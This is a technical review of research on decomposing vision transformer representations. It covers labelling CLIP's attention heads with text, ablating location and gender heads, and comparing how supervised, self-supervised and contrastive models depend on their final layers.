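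The subtraction keeps the list from filling up with synonyms, but it also makes the later descriptions less exact. The fifth text, for example, represents only what remains of its embedding after removing four other directions. The list also describes only what changes between images, so a head that wrote the same "dog" vector for every image would get no dog label.

Gandelsman and colleagues ran TextSpan on the last four layers of ViT-L, using a pool of 3,498 short descriptions that ChatGPT wrote. These are some of the top descriptions. Layer numbers start from 0, so layer 23 is the last.

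| Head | Role given | Some of its top five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colours | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 3", "The number fifteen" |
| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter T" |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Geographical location | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
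| Layer 20, head 0 | None | "Picture taken in Hungary", "Playful siblings", "Futuristic technological concept" |

Several heads often share a property. For example, at least four heads in layers 21 and 22 have descriptions that are mostly colours. The paper's head numbers may be unreliable, because it lists the same five texture descriptions under head 12 of layer 23 in one place and under head 0 of layer 22 in another.

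In an informal check, the images whose head contributions best matched a description showed what the description named. Comparing images by a single head's contributions also found images that were similar in one specific respect. With a colour head, an image's nearest neighbours had similar colours, and with the counting head, they showed the same number of objects.

### How much the descriptions capture

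Gandelsman and colleagues then tested whether the descriptions preserve the information the model uses. They projected each late head's contribution onto the directions of its descriptions and mean-ablated everything else. With 60 descriptions per head, ViT-L had 72.77% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.25% for the intact model.

This is weaker support for the descriptions than it appears. A head's contribution is a vector with 768 entries, but each head in ViT-L passes its information through a vector with only 64 entries, so its contributions can vary along only about 64 directions. TextSpan first projects every text into the space of those directions, so 60 independent texts span most of it regardless of their content. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) likewise found that head outputs in vision transformers are low-dimensional.

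The pool of ChatGPT descriptions gave higher accuracy than the 3,498 most common English words or the same number of random vectors, at every set size from 10 to 60 texts per head. A pool of 28,767 descriptions written for the ImageNet classes reached a given accuracy with fewer texts per head, but its advantage had mostly disappeared at 60, as expected if 60 directions nearly span the space.

The labels also depend more directly on the pool, since TextSpan can only choose from the texts it is given. After seeing the first results, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. This let them describe colour heads in more detail, but if the pool has no text for what a head tracks, TextSpan will label that head with texts that fit poorly.

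"Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition" acknowledges that many heads have no single clear role and gives three possible reasons. Some heads may not track any coherent property, the pool of candidate descriptions may lack the right ones, or several heads may have a coherent role only together. TextSpan cannot distinguish these cases because it treats each head separately and always returns a list of descriptions.

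### Six models and two sets of labels

Each head's list of descriptions still needs a summary label, such as "colours" or "locations". In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to assign these labels, giving it five hand-labelled heads as examples. They labelled heads in the last four layers of six models, three from OpenAI and three from OpenCLIP. They then measured how often heads in a model share a label, and checked by hand how many heads have a label that fits at least three of their top five descriptions.

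The follow-up *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) used the same six kinds of model, but it counted a description as fitting only if GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude all agreed that it did.

| Model | Label sharing, 2024 (lower is more distinct) | Heads with at least 3 of 5 fitting, 2024 | Heads with at least 3 of 5 fitting, 2025 | Heads with all 5 fitting, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 0.437 | 43.7% | 75.0% | 16.7% |
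| ViT-B/32, OpenCLIP | 0.520 | 14.5% | 62.6% | 22.9% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 0.500 | 35.4% | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenCLIP | 0.541 | 16.6% | 77.1% | 27.1% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 0.359 | 45.3% | 65.7% | 25.0% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenCLIP | 0.343 | 56.2% | 84.4% | 32.8% |

The 2024 paper concluded that larger CLIP models are easier to interpret because their heads share fewer labels and match them better. The column for heads that fit all five descriptions supports this. But when only three descriptions have to fit, OpenAI's ViT-L has the highest share of qualifying heads among OpenAI's three models in the 2024 count and the lowest in the 2025 count. The figure for OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 rises from 16.6% in the 2024 paper to 77.1% in the 2025 paper, even though the later paper required three judges to agree.

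The labels probably explain part of the difference. In the 2025 paper, some of the heads whose five descriptions all fit have labels such as "Descriptive", "Visual" and "Subjects", which would suit almost any description of an image. A vague label makes a head look more consistent without clarifying its role. *DeAR* (2026) groups the descriptions by meaning instead of naming each list by hand. It also scores how concentrated each head's list is and keeps a separate class for "mixed heads".

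Neither count involves changing the model, so neither shows whether a head's label predicts what happens when a researcher removes the head.

### Removing the location heads

Waterbirds is a dataset of waterbird and landbird photographs pasted onto water and land backgrounds. Models tend to misclassify birds whose background doesn't match their type. Gandelsman and colleagues predicted that if some heads supply the location, removing them would reduce these errors. They read the TextSpan descriptions, marked every head that seemed to track geography or scene, and mean-ablated those heads' direct effects. As a control, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result.

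Yeo, Mao and colleagues later repeated the experiment with their own labelling in *Debiasing CLIP* (2025). The table gives worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

| OpenCLIP model | Intact (2023) | Location heads removed (2023) | Best of five random sets (2023) | Intact (2025) | Location heads removed (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | 57.5% | 52.3% | 49.7% | 62.3% |
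| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% | 44.5% | 61.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% | 50.3% | 58.7% |

The 2023 ViT-L result is the most impressive, and its details match the prediction. Accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9% for landbirds on water and from 66.2% to 77.8% for waterbirds on land, while it changed by a point or less for the two groups with matching backgrounds. The TextSpan descriptions came from ImageNet images, so the choice of heads was not fitted to Waterbirds. The random control gained 10 points, but it is a demanding baseline because it was the best of five attempts.

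In the replication, ViT-L gained 17 points instead of 25. Yeo and colleagues note that people can disagree about which lists describe a location, which may explain part of the difference. The starting values for ViT-H also differ by 13 points between the papers, which is more than the gain from removing heads in either paper. Differences in set-up, perhaps in the wording of the class names, therefore have a large effect on these results.

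In the 2023 experiment, background accounted for only some of ViT-H's errors. The intact model recognised 69.8% of waterbirds even on water, compared with 96.4% of landbirds on land. Removing the location heads raised accuracy for landbirds on water from 71.0% to 87.9%, but the model still misclassified most waterbirds on land. Overall accuracy improved by 7.1 points, about the same as for ViT-B.

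The gains did not carry over to CounterAnimal, a harder test with images of animals in unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on grass. The model must choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Yeo and colleagues found that removing the location heads lowered accuracy on these images, for instance from 66.1% to 62.5% for ViT-L. With so many classes, even an unusual background may help the model rule out many wrong answers.

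In their 2025 paper, Madasu and colleagues tested the same role on Country-211, a task that requires location because the model has to name the country where a photograph was taken. Setting the attention weights of the location heads to zero cut the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 from 22.81% to 14.09%. Only one of the heads they list as fully consistent for this model is labeled "Locations", so a single head may be responsible for much of the drop.

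### Where the label and the role come apart

Yeo and colleagues also searched, without using descriptions, for the heads responsible for the background errors. For images of birds on mismatched backgrounds, they computed how much each head's direct effect favoured one kind of bird over the other. They then compared the heads that contributed most when the model was wrong with those that contributed most when it was right.

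In ViT-L, the search identified only one head as harmful, head 14 in layer 23. Its top TextSpan descriptions mention dogs, soaring birds, swimming fish, bikes and boats, so anyone choosing heads by their descriptions would have classed it as an object head and kept it. Mean-ablating it raised worst-group accuracy from 44.5% to 51.8%.

In ViT-B/16, the same search found head 10 of layer 10, whose descriptions include "Tranquil boating on a lake" and "Serene garden pond". Yeo and colleagues argue that such heads link the background to a kind of bird, rather than just representing location as the descriptions might suggest. To test this, they asked CLIP to classify the background instead of the bird. Removing the heads they had identified as causing the bird errors hurt this task much less than removing the heads that contributed most to correct background answers. The heads behind the bird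 errors are apparently not the main source of information about the background, even though they use it in a way that leads CLIP to misclassify birds.

Correcting a model by removing the heads that represent the background destroys information that other tasks need, whereas removing the link would leave most of that information in place. TextSpan cannot distinguish the representation from the link, because it analyzes how a head's output varies, not how that variation relates to the model's mistakes.

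### A head that carries gender

The most detailed study of a single head's role concerns gender. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) examined how OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 classifies 25,416 photographs of people in 42 professions. The intact model classified 64.30% of the photographs correctly. It labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors.

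For each head and profession, they averaged the head's contributions over the photographs and compared the average with texts for the profession and for gender groups. They flagged a head if one gender text stood out clearly from the others and the head aligned somewhat with the profession. Separately, they ran TextSpan with 48 professions and demographic groups added to the pool, so that it could select texts such as "female" over general descriptions.

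The procedure flagged four heads. Mean-ablating them lowered the average Cramér's V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy slightly, to 64.72%. Cramér's V measures how strongly predictions depend on gender, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Ablating ten random sets of four heads from the same layers left the average at 0.381, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

Most of the effect comes from head 4 in layer 23. These are the results for photographs of female doctors:

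| Heads removed | Labelled "doctor" | Labelled "nurse" | Cramér's V for doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 78.2% | 0.399 |
| Layer 23, head 4 | 26.3% | 60.9% | 0.237 |
| Layer 21, head 2 | 14.0% | 74.3% | 0.355 |
| Layer 21, head 10 | 16.2% | 73.7% | 0.356 |
| Layer 22, head 14 | 13.4% | 78.8% | 0.402 |
| All four | 29.6% | 55.3% | 0.212 |

The descriptions that Gandelsman and colleagues published in 2023 fit this pattern well. The list for head 2 in layer 21 begins with "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man", and the list for head 10 in the same layer includes toddlers, a teacher and a group of seven people. Head 14 in layer 22, which made no useful difference, has descriptions of silver, white, light and shadow. One could therefore have used the general pool to predict which of the four flagged heads was a false alarm.

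Yasser and colleagues chose their thresholds for flagging a head on the same images they used to report the result, which is a weakness. They tried 2,400 combinations and kept the one that reduced gender bias most without lowering accuracy. They offer the random sets as a safeguard, but those sets did not go through a similar search, so the comparison somewhat favors the flagged heads. Choosing the thresholds on half of the photographs and testing on the other half would show whether the result holds for images not used in the search.

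There is independent evidence for head 4 in layer 23, though. Yeo and colleagues had identified the same head a year earlier, using artificial images of workers and their own search method. In their paper, the head's top descriptions are all about people: siblings, a young person, a group of three, and a woman and a man.

These descriptions suggest that the head represents people in general, not just gender. Mean-ablation removes everything the head contributes, so the experiment shows that the head carries gender information that affects predictions, but not that gender is its only role. The search for age bias also identified this head, and removing it slightly increased the age bias for security guards.

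Age was harder to locate. Removing the three heads flagged for age lowered the average Cramér's V only from 0.224 to 0.222. Either many heads carry information about age, or the texts for "young" and "older" don't reliably identify the heads that do.

Removing the gender heads did not make the model neutral. Accuracy rose by 7.6 percentage points for doctors but fell by 5.4 for nurses, because the gender cues that led the model to misclassify female doctors had also helped it classify many nurses correctly. Yasser and colleagues therefore present ablation as a diagnostic tool, not as a remedy for bias.

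### Roles that rest on labels

Interventions provide the strongest evidence for location and gender heads, and weaker evidence for object heads. In the 2025 paper by Madasu and colleagues, silencing the object heads of a ViT-B/32 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, from 87.6% to 86.02%. Silencing the location heads lowered it to 87.02%, and silencing the colour heads lowered it to 87.22%. Silencing the object heads had the largest effect, as expected, but the differences are small.

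The evidence for colour, counting, shape and texture heads consists of descriptions and retrieved images. Testing the colour heads on CIFAR-10 shows only that colour matters little for distinguishing classes such as trucks and frogs. A proper test of the counting head would remove it and measure how accurately the model counts objects in a picture, with the removal of other heads from the same layer as a control. Letter heads have received more attention because they matter for typographic attacks. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that a separate line of work, based on the geometry of head outputs, also found them in the late layers.

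Some evidence also points against strong specialisation. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) measured how unevenly the heads of a vision transformer contribute to its output. The contributions were hardly more concentrated in a few heads than in random groups of the same hidden dimensions. This suggests that a head is not always the natural unit, and that a property may occupy a few dimensions in each of several heads. It doesn't directly contradict the results for CLIP, because a colour head and a shape head could both be active on every image.

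### Heads that CLIP does better without

Finding heads that hurt a particular task does not require labels. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for heads whose removal improves retrieval, the task of finding the right image for a caption or the right caption for an image. They suppressed a head by multiplying its attention to the patch tokens by 0.1 and shifting the remaining weight to the class token. Unlike ablating a head's direct effect, this also changes the input to later layers.

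Each of the 144 heads in a ViT-B version of Chinese-CLIP, a model trained on Chinese captions, was first suppressed on its own. Suppressing the best single head raised mean recall on the validation images from 79.9% to 81.1%. Mean recall averages how often the right answer appears in the top one, top five and top ten. Suppressing all the heads that had helped individually together raised it to 82.5%.

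Lin and colleagues searched for better combinations of heads to suppress, using 1,000 image-caption pairs and either a genetic algorithm or gradient descent on one adjustable gate per head. Good combinations typically suppressed 30% to 40% of the heads. With the genetic algorithm, mean recall for finding COCO images from captions rose from 58.9% to 61.5% for OpenCLIP's ViT-B, and from 66.8% to 68.7% for ViT-H. The largest gain was 11.1 percentage points, for the ViT-H version of Chinese-CLIP. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1 to 1.5 points after they added 500 examples in the style of ImageNet's text templates to the search.

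Madasu and colleagues found that silencing the heads with the most consistent labels badly hurt performance. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, it reduced accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, from 77.37% to 55.52%. On several other datasets, silencing the same number of randomly chosen heads did much less harm than silencing the consistent ones. These findings are compatible with those of Lin and colleagues, who chose heads for their effect on the task rather than by label.

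The heads that Lin and colleagues suppressed are useful for some kinds of image. On everyday photographs from a separate benchmark, suppressing them raised the share of captions for which the ViT-B model ranked the right image first from 74.8% to 77.4%. On pictures of code, calculations and translated text, that share fell from 17.1% to 14.6%. Lin and colleagues partly blame CLIP's inability to reason about such material, but that explains the low starting score better than the drop. The drop more likely occurred because, as they also say, the search for heads to suppress used ordinary photographs, so nothing in it favored keeping heads that matter mainly for other kinds of image.

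## The same decomposition in classifiers and self-supervised models

TextSpan can describe CLIP's heads in words because the heads' contributions lie in the same space as text embeddings. Most vision transformers have no text encoder, so researchers have to label their components by comparing internal states with the model's own class weights, or by learning a map from the model's space into CLIP's. With both methods, researchers can compare CLIP with supervised and self-supervised models, and they have found that the models differ in how much they depend on their last few layers.

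### Class weights as a dictionary

A classification head has one weight vector per class, and every token in the residual stream has the same number of dimensions as those vectors. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, therefore applied the head to every token after every layer, although training normally applies it only to the final class token. They measured how well a token identifies the right class with

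$$r = 1 - \frac{k}{C},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $k$ is how many of them score higher than the right one. A value of 1 means that the right class comes first.

In the last layer of a supervised ViT-B/32, 60.7% of patch tokens ranked the right class first among 1,000. The figure was between 52% and 80% for the five other ImageNet models tested. It was lowest in a ViT that averages its patch tokens instead of using a class token, probably because the average can be right even when many individual tokens are wrong.

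Class information builds up gradually across layers in both the class token and the patch tokens. It appears earlier in patches that show the object than in background patches. But by the last layer of the ViT-B/32, the object's class also ranked first for 56.2% of background tokens, compared with 71.9% of object tokens. Background tokens might copy the class from object tokens through attention, or the class weights might include typical surroundings. When Vilas and colleagues removed the object's tokens from the input, the rate for background tokens fell to 38.7%, which suggests that both explanations are partly right.

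Blocking attention between patch tokens cut the overall rate from 60.7% to 0.12%. Some of the drop may be general damage from such a drastic change. Murphy's attention-free model shows that classes can be identified from each patch independently when training requires it. Blocking attention from the patch tokens to the class token had no effect, so the patch tokens do not get their class information from it.

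In every model, attention blocks raised the correct class's score in more tokens than expected by chance during at least some stages. In all but the averaging model, MLP blocks did so only around the second-to-last layer. That is the last layer where an MLP block can affect the output by changing the patch tokens, because the class token last attends to them in the final attention block.

The usual alternative is to train a new linear classifier on each layer's tokens. In some layers, these classifiers recovered the class more accurately than the model's own head did. But a trained classifier can find information that the model doesn't use. When Vilas and colleagues removed tokens in order of the new classifiers' scores, the scores did not reliably predict which tokens the model's output depended on.

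### When patch tokens are inverted

Applying the head to patch tokens assumes that a patch showing a zebra will score high for "zebra". Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) tested this assumption on dozens of models in *The Explainability Illusion*. For CLIP models, they replaced the class weights with text embeddings. They then counted the images in which object patches scored higher on average than background patches.

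| Model | Training | Images where the object scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 98.4% |
| DeiT-B/16 | Labels | 92.2% |
| DeiT-S/16 | Labels | 1.4% |
| ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation | Labels | 6.4% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | Self-supervised | 94.4% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Self-supervised | 63.5% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/16 | Captions | 2.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | Captions | 2.2% |

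Every contrastive model tested had inverted patch scores, but the training objective cannot fully explain the inversion. DeiT, a family of ViTs trained on ImageNet with heavy data augmentation, has normal patch scores in its Base size and inverted ones in its Small size. In small ViTs trained on artificial images, even the random seed could determine which pattern appeared.

Inversion doesn't have to hurt accuracy, because the class token reads patch tokens through each head's matrix $W_{VO}$. If the patches store evidence for "zebra" with a minus sign and the matrix multiplies it by −1, the class token receives the correct evidence. Schaffer and colleagues proved that this can happen in a one-layer model whose value matrix is proportional to a number $\alpha$. Every $\alpha > 0$ (normal patch scores) and every $\alpha \le -1$ (inverted patch scores) can give exactly the same optimal logits,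 so the training loss doesn't favor either.

This probably also explains why the heatmaps of Gandelsman and colleagues locate objects in CLIP even though its patch tokens are inverted. Those heatmaps measure what a token contributes after $W_{VO}$ has acted on it. It is safer to compare models by these contributions than by their raw patch tokens.

### Extracting contributions automatically

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the decomposition to models with more complicated architectures. Swin restricts attention to windows of the image and merges neighbouring patches between stages. MaxViT combines attention with convolutions. Working out the sum by hand for each architecture would be slow, so they wrote an algorithm, RepDecompose, that starts at the final vector and works backwards through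 the operations that produced it:

1. At an addition, follow both inputs.
2. At a linear operation such as a matrix multiplication, split the input into pieces and apply the operation to each piece.
3. Where an operation sums over tokens or joins attention heads, keep the separate terms.
4. At a nonlinear operation, stop and treat its output as one piece.

The algorithm treats layer normalisation as linear because it uses the scale recorded in that run. It also stops at the input of each attention or MLP block, so the pieces are direct effects. In a plain ViT, they are the same kind of contribution that Gandelsman and colleagues computed for CLIP.

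### Mapping contributions into CLIP's space

The second step, CompAlign, gives each component $i$ its own linear map $f_i$ into CLIP's space. It trains the maps so that the translated contributions $f_i(c_i)$ add up to a vector pointing in the same direction as CLIP's embedding $v$ of the same image. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, v\Big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_i \big\|f_i^{\top} f_i - I\big\|_F .$$

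Training uses ImageNet images without labels. The first term constrains only the sum, so on its own it would allow maps that distort individual components. For example, if a head's contribution encodes mostly shape and a little texture, a map could shrink the shape part and magnify the texture part while other maps compensate. The head would then look like a texture head after translation.

Balasubramanian and colleagues rule this out with two conditions. If a vector $u$ is no longer than $w$, then $f_i(u)$ must be no longer than $f_i(w)$. The same must hold when different maps translate the two vectors. The first condition implies that vectors of equal length stay equal in length, so each map multiplies every length by a constant. The second makes that constant the same for all maps. Dot products depend only on lengths, because

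$$u\cdot w = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(\|u+w\|^2 - \|u-w\|^2\big),$$

so every map must satisfy $f_i^{\top} f_i = kI$ with a shared $k$. Apart from a common scale, such a map can only rotate or reflect its input. It preserves angles and relative sizes, so a feature that is faint in the model stays faint after translation.

The second term of the loss pushes the maps towards this property with $k = 1$ but does not enforce it. The maps cannot be exactly orthogonal when CLIP's space has fewer dimensions than the model's, because some directions must then map to zero. This happens, for example, when mapping a 768-dimensional DeiT-B into a 512-dimensional CLIP space.

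### What a match rate of 0.185 supports

DeiT's classification head makes it possible to check the translated labels. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran TextSpan on each component of a DeiT-B/16, using the head's class weights in place of text embeddings, and got ten ImageNet classes per component. They then translated the contributions into CLIP's space, ran TextSpan again with CLIP's embeddings of the class names, and counted exact matches between the two lists.

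| Method | Average match rate | Average cosine distance from CLIP's embedding |
|---|---|---|
| One map shared by all components | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Separate maps without the orthogonality term | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| CompAlign | 0.185 | 0.17 |

On average, fewer than two of the ten labels matched. Ten classes picked at random from 1,000 would match at a rate of 0.01, so the translation preserves some information about each component. Exact matching is also strict, since "bookstore" does not count as a match for "library". TextSpan also picks its labels one after another, so a small change in the first choice can alter all the later ones.

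Even so, the rate is too low to trust the list for any single component. Balasubramanian and colleagues show one component whose labels from DeiT's own head include "wardrobe", "medicine cabinet", "refrigerator" and "dining table", which suggest furnished rooms. CompAlign's list for the same component shares three labels with the first list but also contains "snorkel", "red wolf" and "Norwich Terrier". Someone who saw only CompAlign's list could easily miss the theme.

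The table also gives weak support for the orthogonality term. Separate maps account for most of the gain over a shared map, and the term adds only 0.03. These results come from one model, and the paper gives no error estimates.

A shared map may still work for a model's overall feature vector. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses a single affine map (a linear map plus a constant) from a classifier's features to CLIP's. The low score of 0.08 applies to individual components, which have to be translated separately.

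In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) learn a map for smaller units, namely single dimensions of the residual stream, which they call neurons, and sparse autoencoder features. Their contrastive loss aligns a layer's activations with CLIP's embeddings of both the input image and the name of the predicted class. They criticise Balasubramanian and colleagues' method for being limited to ViT components such as heads.

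For output neurons, whose correct label is simply the class they score, MICLIP chose the right class every time in a supervised ViT-B/16. This is a much easier test than the one on DeiT, because MICLIP trains on predicted class names and the output neurons determine those predictions. The interventions are more informative. For each ImageNet class, Shi and colleagues set to zero the five units in the tenth layer that MICLIP matched most closely to it. This changed accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

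| Units removed | Supervised ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | −0.04 | −1.50 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | −32.04 | −17.70 |

Removing the neurons barely affected the supervised model, so a label that relates a neuron to a class does not mean the model depends on that neuron. The sparse features had large effects in both models, which suggests they are better units for this purpose.

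### Removing layers from the end

Balasubramanian and colleagues compared six models using a method that does not need text labels. They mean-ablated the direct effects of whole layers, starting with the last layer and working backwards, and measured ImageNet accuracy after each step.

| Model | Objective | Training data | Effect of removing the last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B/16, Swin-B, MaxViT-S | Labels | ImageNet | Gradual decline |
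| DINO ViT-B/16 | Self-supervised | ImageNet | Gradual decline |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | Self-supervised | 142 million selected web images | Rapid collapse |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Captions | Subset of LAION-2B | Rapid collapse |

CLIP and DINOv2 dropped to zero accuracy after losing their last few layers. The four ImageNet-trained models reached zero only after losing more than half of their layers, and losing the last four layers hardly affected MaxViT.

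The direct effects in this experiment capture a late layer's full influence, which direct effects usually do not. In a plain ViT, a late layer can affect the output only directly or through later layers, and the experiment removes those later layers too. This leaves the class token from an earlier layer, plus a constant vector. The curves therefore show how well the final read-out works on earlier states, much like the layer-by-layer measurements of Vilas and colleagues. The class token becomes readable only near the end in CLIP and DINOv2, but it is partly readable well before that in DeiT and DINO.

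Balasubramanian and colleagues attribute the gradual decline to redundancy, meaning that ImageNet-trained models encode useful features several times across their layers. The curves are consistent with this, but they do not show that two layers write the same information. The models might instead classify easy images using early layers and harder images using later ones, which would also produce a gradual decline.

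CLIP has redundant parts too. Lin and colleagues found that suppressing some of CLIP's heads improves retrieval, and that these heads are concentrated in the first and last layers. CLIP can therefore depend heavily on its last layers as a group even when many of their heads are dispensable.

### Training data, objective or recipe

The split matches the difference in training data across all six models. The objective alone cannot explain it, because DINO and DINOv2 are both self-supervised and fall on different sides. A model trained on ImageNet has to represent only that distribution, so it may form useful directions early. CLIP and DINOv2 have to represent a much wider range of images, so they may form the final embedding only in the last layers. This mechanism is speculative, and only two models in the comparison were trained on broader data. DINOv2 also differs from DINO in its objective,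 which includes a loss on individual patches.

*TOAST* (Cannistraci, Antonelli and colleagues, 2024) later supported the difference between DeiT and DINOv2. It replaced one block at a time (attention plus MLP) with a linear map fitted on 500 images. This is a reasonably independent check because the rest of the network still runs. Replacing DeiT's earliest blocks had the most effect and replacing its latest had the least, whereas DINOv2 showed nearly the opposite pattern. Replacing the last block of DeiT-S barely changed its ImageNet accuracy, from 73.85% to 73.78%, while replacing a late block of the Small DINOv2 lowered accuracy by 17.02 percentage points.

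The same experiment complicates the division between supervised and self-supervised models. Cannistraci and colleagues found that in ordinary supervised ViTs, the middle blocks were easiest to replace and the blocks at both ends were harder, so training on labels is evidently not enough to make the last blocks dispensable.

In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, Viespoli and Nanni (2026) compared two supervised models with the same architecture. They removed the blocks that changed their input least, from anywhere in the network. A ViT-B pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on ImageNet lost 7 percentage points of accuracy after one removal and fell to 3.3% after four. DeiT-B, trained only on ImageNet, tolerated roughly twice as many removals. This fits the data explanation, but DeiT-B was also trained with stronger augmentation and regularisation,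 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

DINOv2 looks robust in their experiments, where its Giant version kept 98.4% of its original accuracy after losing 10 of its 40 blocks. This is consistent with the rapid collapse that Balasubramanian and colleagues saw, because they used a 12-block model and always removed the last layers first. A 40-block model can have many dispensable blocks and still need its final ones.

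The training recipe can change robustness on its own. *ADMN* (2025) starts from a ViT pretrained to reconstruct hidden patches of images, then fine-tunes it on ImageNet labels with or without LayerDrop, which skips random layers during training. These are the results when whole layers are removed afterwards:

| Layers removed | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with LayerDrop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.16% | 79.91% |
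| 3 | 72.97% | 77.64% |
| 5 | 64.27% | 75.44% |
| 7 | 13.74% | 66.67% |

The models in both columns have the same architecture, data and pretraining, but their accuracies differ by 53 points when seven layers are removed. A model's tolerance for missing layers can therefore depend on the recipe even when the data is the same. The removed layers were spread through the network, so this test differs from removing the last layers.

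Training data is the best single explanation for the original six models, but the evidence does not separate its effect from that of the training recipe. One could test this directly by training the same ViT with DINO's recipe on ImageNet and on a broad web dataset, then removing the last layers from each model. Training supervised and contrastive models on both datasets would show whether the objective also has an effect.

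The objective may still matter in ways that layer removal does not detect. *Spec$^2$R* (2026) compares DINO with DeiT-III, a later supervised version of DeiT, by following the residual stream along the main directions of the final patch tokens. It finds a pattern in the MLP blocks that recurs across supervised ViTs.

### How feature roles spread over components

Balasubramanian and colleagues found that properties such as colour or location rarely belong to a single component. In the ImageNet-trained models, many components encode the same property. The researchers therefore score each component on every property instead of giving it one label.

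To score a component for "location", for example, they take texts such as "beach", "forest" and "city" and find perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$ that span the text embeddings. The score is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{corr}\Big(b_j\cdot f_i(c_i),\; b_j\cdot \sum_m f_m(c_m)\Big),$$

where the correlation runs over images. A component scores high if its contribution rises and falls with the model's total along the location directions.

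They checked the scores against a second ranking of the components, based on how well each component's similarity to the texts tracks CLIP's own. The average rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.68 for DeiT to 0.85 for MaxViT, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both rankings use the same translated contributions, so the comparison tests whether they are consistent with each other, not whether the model depends on the components.

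*ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* provides a harder test of the score, using models that need no translation into CLIP's space. It keeps only the top 5% of heads and sets all other components' contributions to zero. These are the average accuracies over ten datasets:

| How the heads were chosen | OpenCLIP ViT-L | BLIP-L, another image-text model |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the task's classes | 73% | 60% |
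| Correlation with the whole output, ignoring the task | 71% | 58% |
| At random | 33% | 28% |
| No heads removed | 70% | 59% |

The score identifies useful heads, but so does a simpler measure that ignores the task. The score may therefore work largely because it finds heads that contribute strongly to the output in general. Taking the task into account mattered more for street-number images, where it raised OpenCLIP's accuracy from 48% to 57%.

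The number of components needed for a property differs between models. In DeiT, many individual components could each be used to find images of forests or beaches. Single components in Swin and MaxViT responded weakly to every property, although groups responded well. Balasubramanian and colleagues used about nine components in these two models, and about three in the others, to find images that resembled a reference image in one respect. They adjusted the number for each image, so these figures are a rough guide.

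One of these searches used a leopard-print handbag as the reference image. The "pattern" components retrieved leopards, while the "fabric" components retrieved bags made of similar glossy material. CLIP's space was used only to choose the components, and the images were compared in the model's own space. The specialisation therefore exists in the model and was not created by the translation.

Other properties of heads seem to hold across training methods. *ResiDual* finds that head outputs lie on increasingly curved surfaces in later layers of CLIP, supervised ViTs and DINOv2. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) sorts heads by the information their attention uses and finds the same three functional classes in a supervised ViT and DINOv2, though the classes are slightly more distinct in DINOv2.

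### Removing location from six models

Balasubramanian and colleagues also used the scores to repeat the Waterbirds experiment. In each model, they mean-ablated the ten components most strongly associated with location but not with birds. They rebuilt the dataset to exclude backgrounds that already contained birds, so their accuracies cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones for CLIP.

| Model | Worst group | Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
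|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 73.3% → 81.5% | 98.5% → 97.1% | 99.1% → 98.0% |
| OpenCLIP | 50.7% → 74.4% | 92.0% → 81.4% | 94.8% → 85.7% |
| DINO | 80.0% → 91.1% | 98.5% → 94.4% | 98.2% → 95.6% |
| DINOv2 | 96.7% → 97.8% | 99.4% → 98.9% | 100.0% → 99.7% |
| Swin | 83.4% → 87.1% | 98.9% → 98.9% | 99.4% → 99.4% |
| MaxViT | 77.7% → 81.4% | 95.9% → 94.2% | 97.0% → 96.1% |

Worst-group accuracy rose in every model, so the scores are useful even though the individual labels are unreliable. OpenCLIP gained the most but lost about ten points on birds with matching backgrounds. The intact model had probably relied on those backgrounds for some of its correct answers.

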